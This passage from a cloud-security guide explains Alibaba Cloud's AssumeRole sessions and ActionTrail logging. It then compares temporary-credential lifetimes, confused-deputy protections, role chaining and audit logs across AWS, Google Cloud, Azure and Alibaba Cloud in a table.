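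Alibaba's AssumeRole call also accepts a session name and a policy that narrows the session's permissions, so the broker can limit the agent to three buckets, as it does on AWS. Sessions last an hour by default, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours for a role. The vendor can use one role's temporary credentials to assume another, which makes its chain possible. AWS's one-hour limit on chained sessions may not apply on Alibaba, so the vendor should test this before building the limit into its renewal code.

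ActionTrail is Alibaba's counterpart to CloudTrail. Its entries include the role and the session name, so you can search for `outage-4821` there too. The broker should still record the ID of every temporary key it receives.

### The four providers compared

The lifetimes below are the longest a single credential can last, not how long a thief can keep obtaining new ones.

| Provider | Temporary credential | Maximum life | Protection against a confused deputy | Chain | Log |
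|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | STS credentials for a role | 12 hours, or one hour for a chained role | External ID | One AssumeRole call for each role | CloudTrail, with key IDs and a source identity to link entries |
| Google Cloud | Access token for a service account | One hour by default, 12 hours if an organisation policy allows it | A service account for each customer | One request that lists the accounts in between | Cloud Audit Logs, with the delegation history in the entry |
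| Azure | Entra ID access token | Usually 60 to 90 minutes, about 24 hours for a managed identity | An application for each customer, or proof of who controls the tenant | None; separate identities, with a token exchange between them | Sign-in logs for tokens, activity log for changes |
| Alibaba Cloud | STS token for a RAM role | 12 hours if the role allows it | External ID | One AssumeRole call for each role | ActionTrail, with the role and session name |
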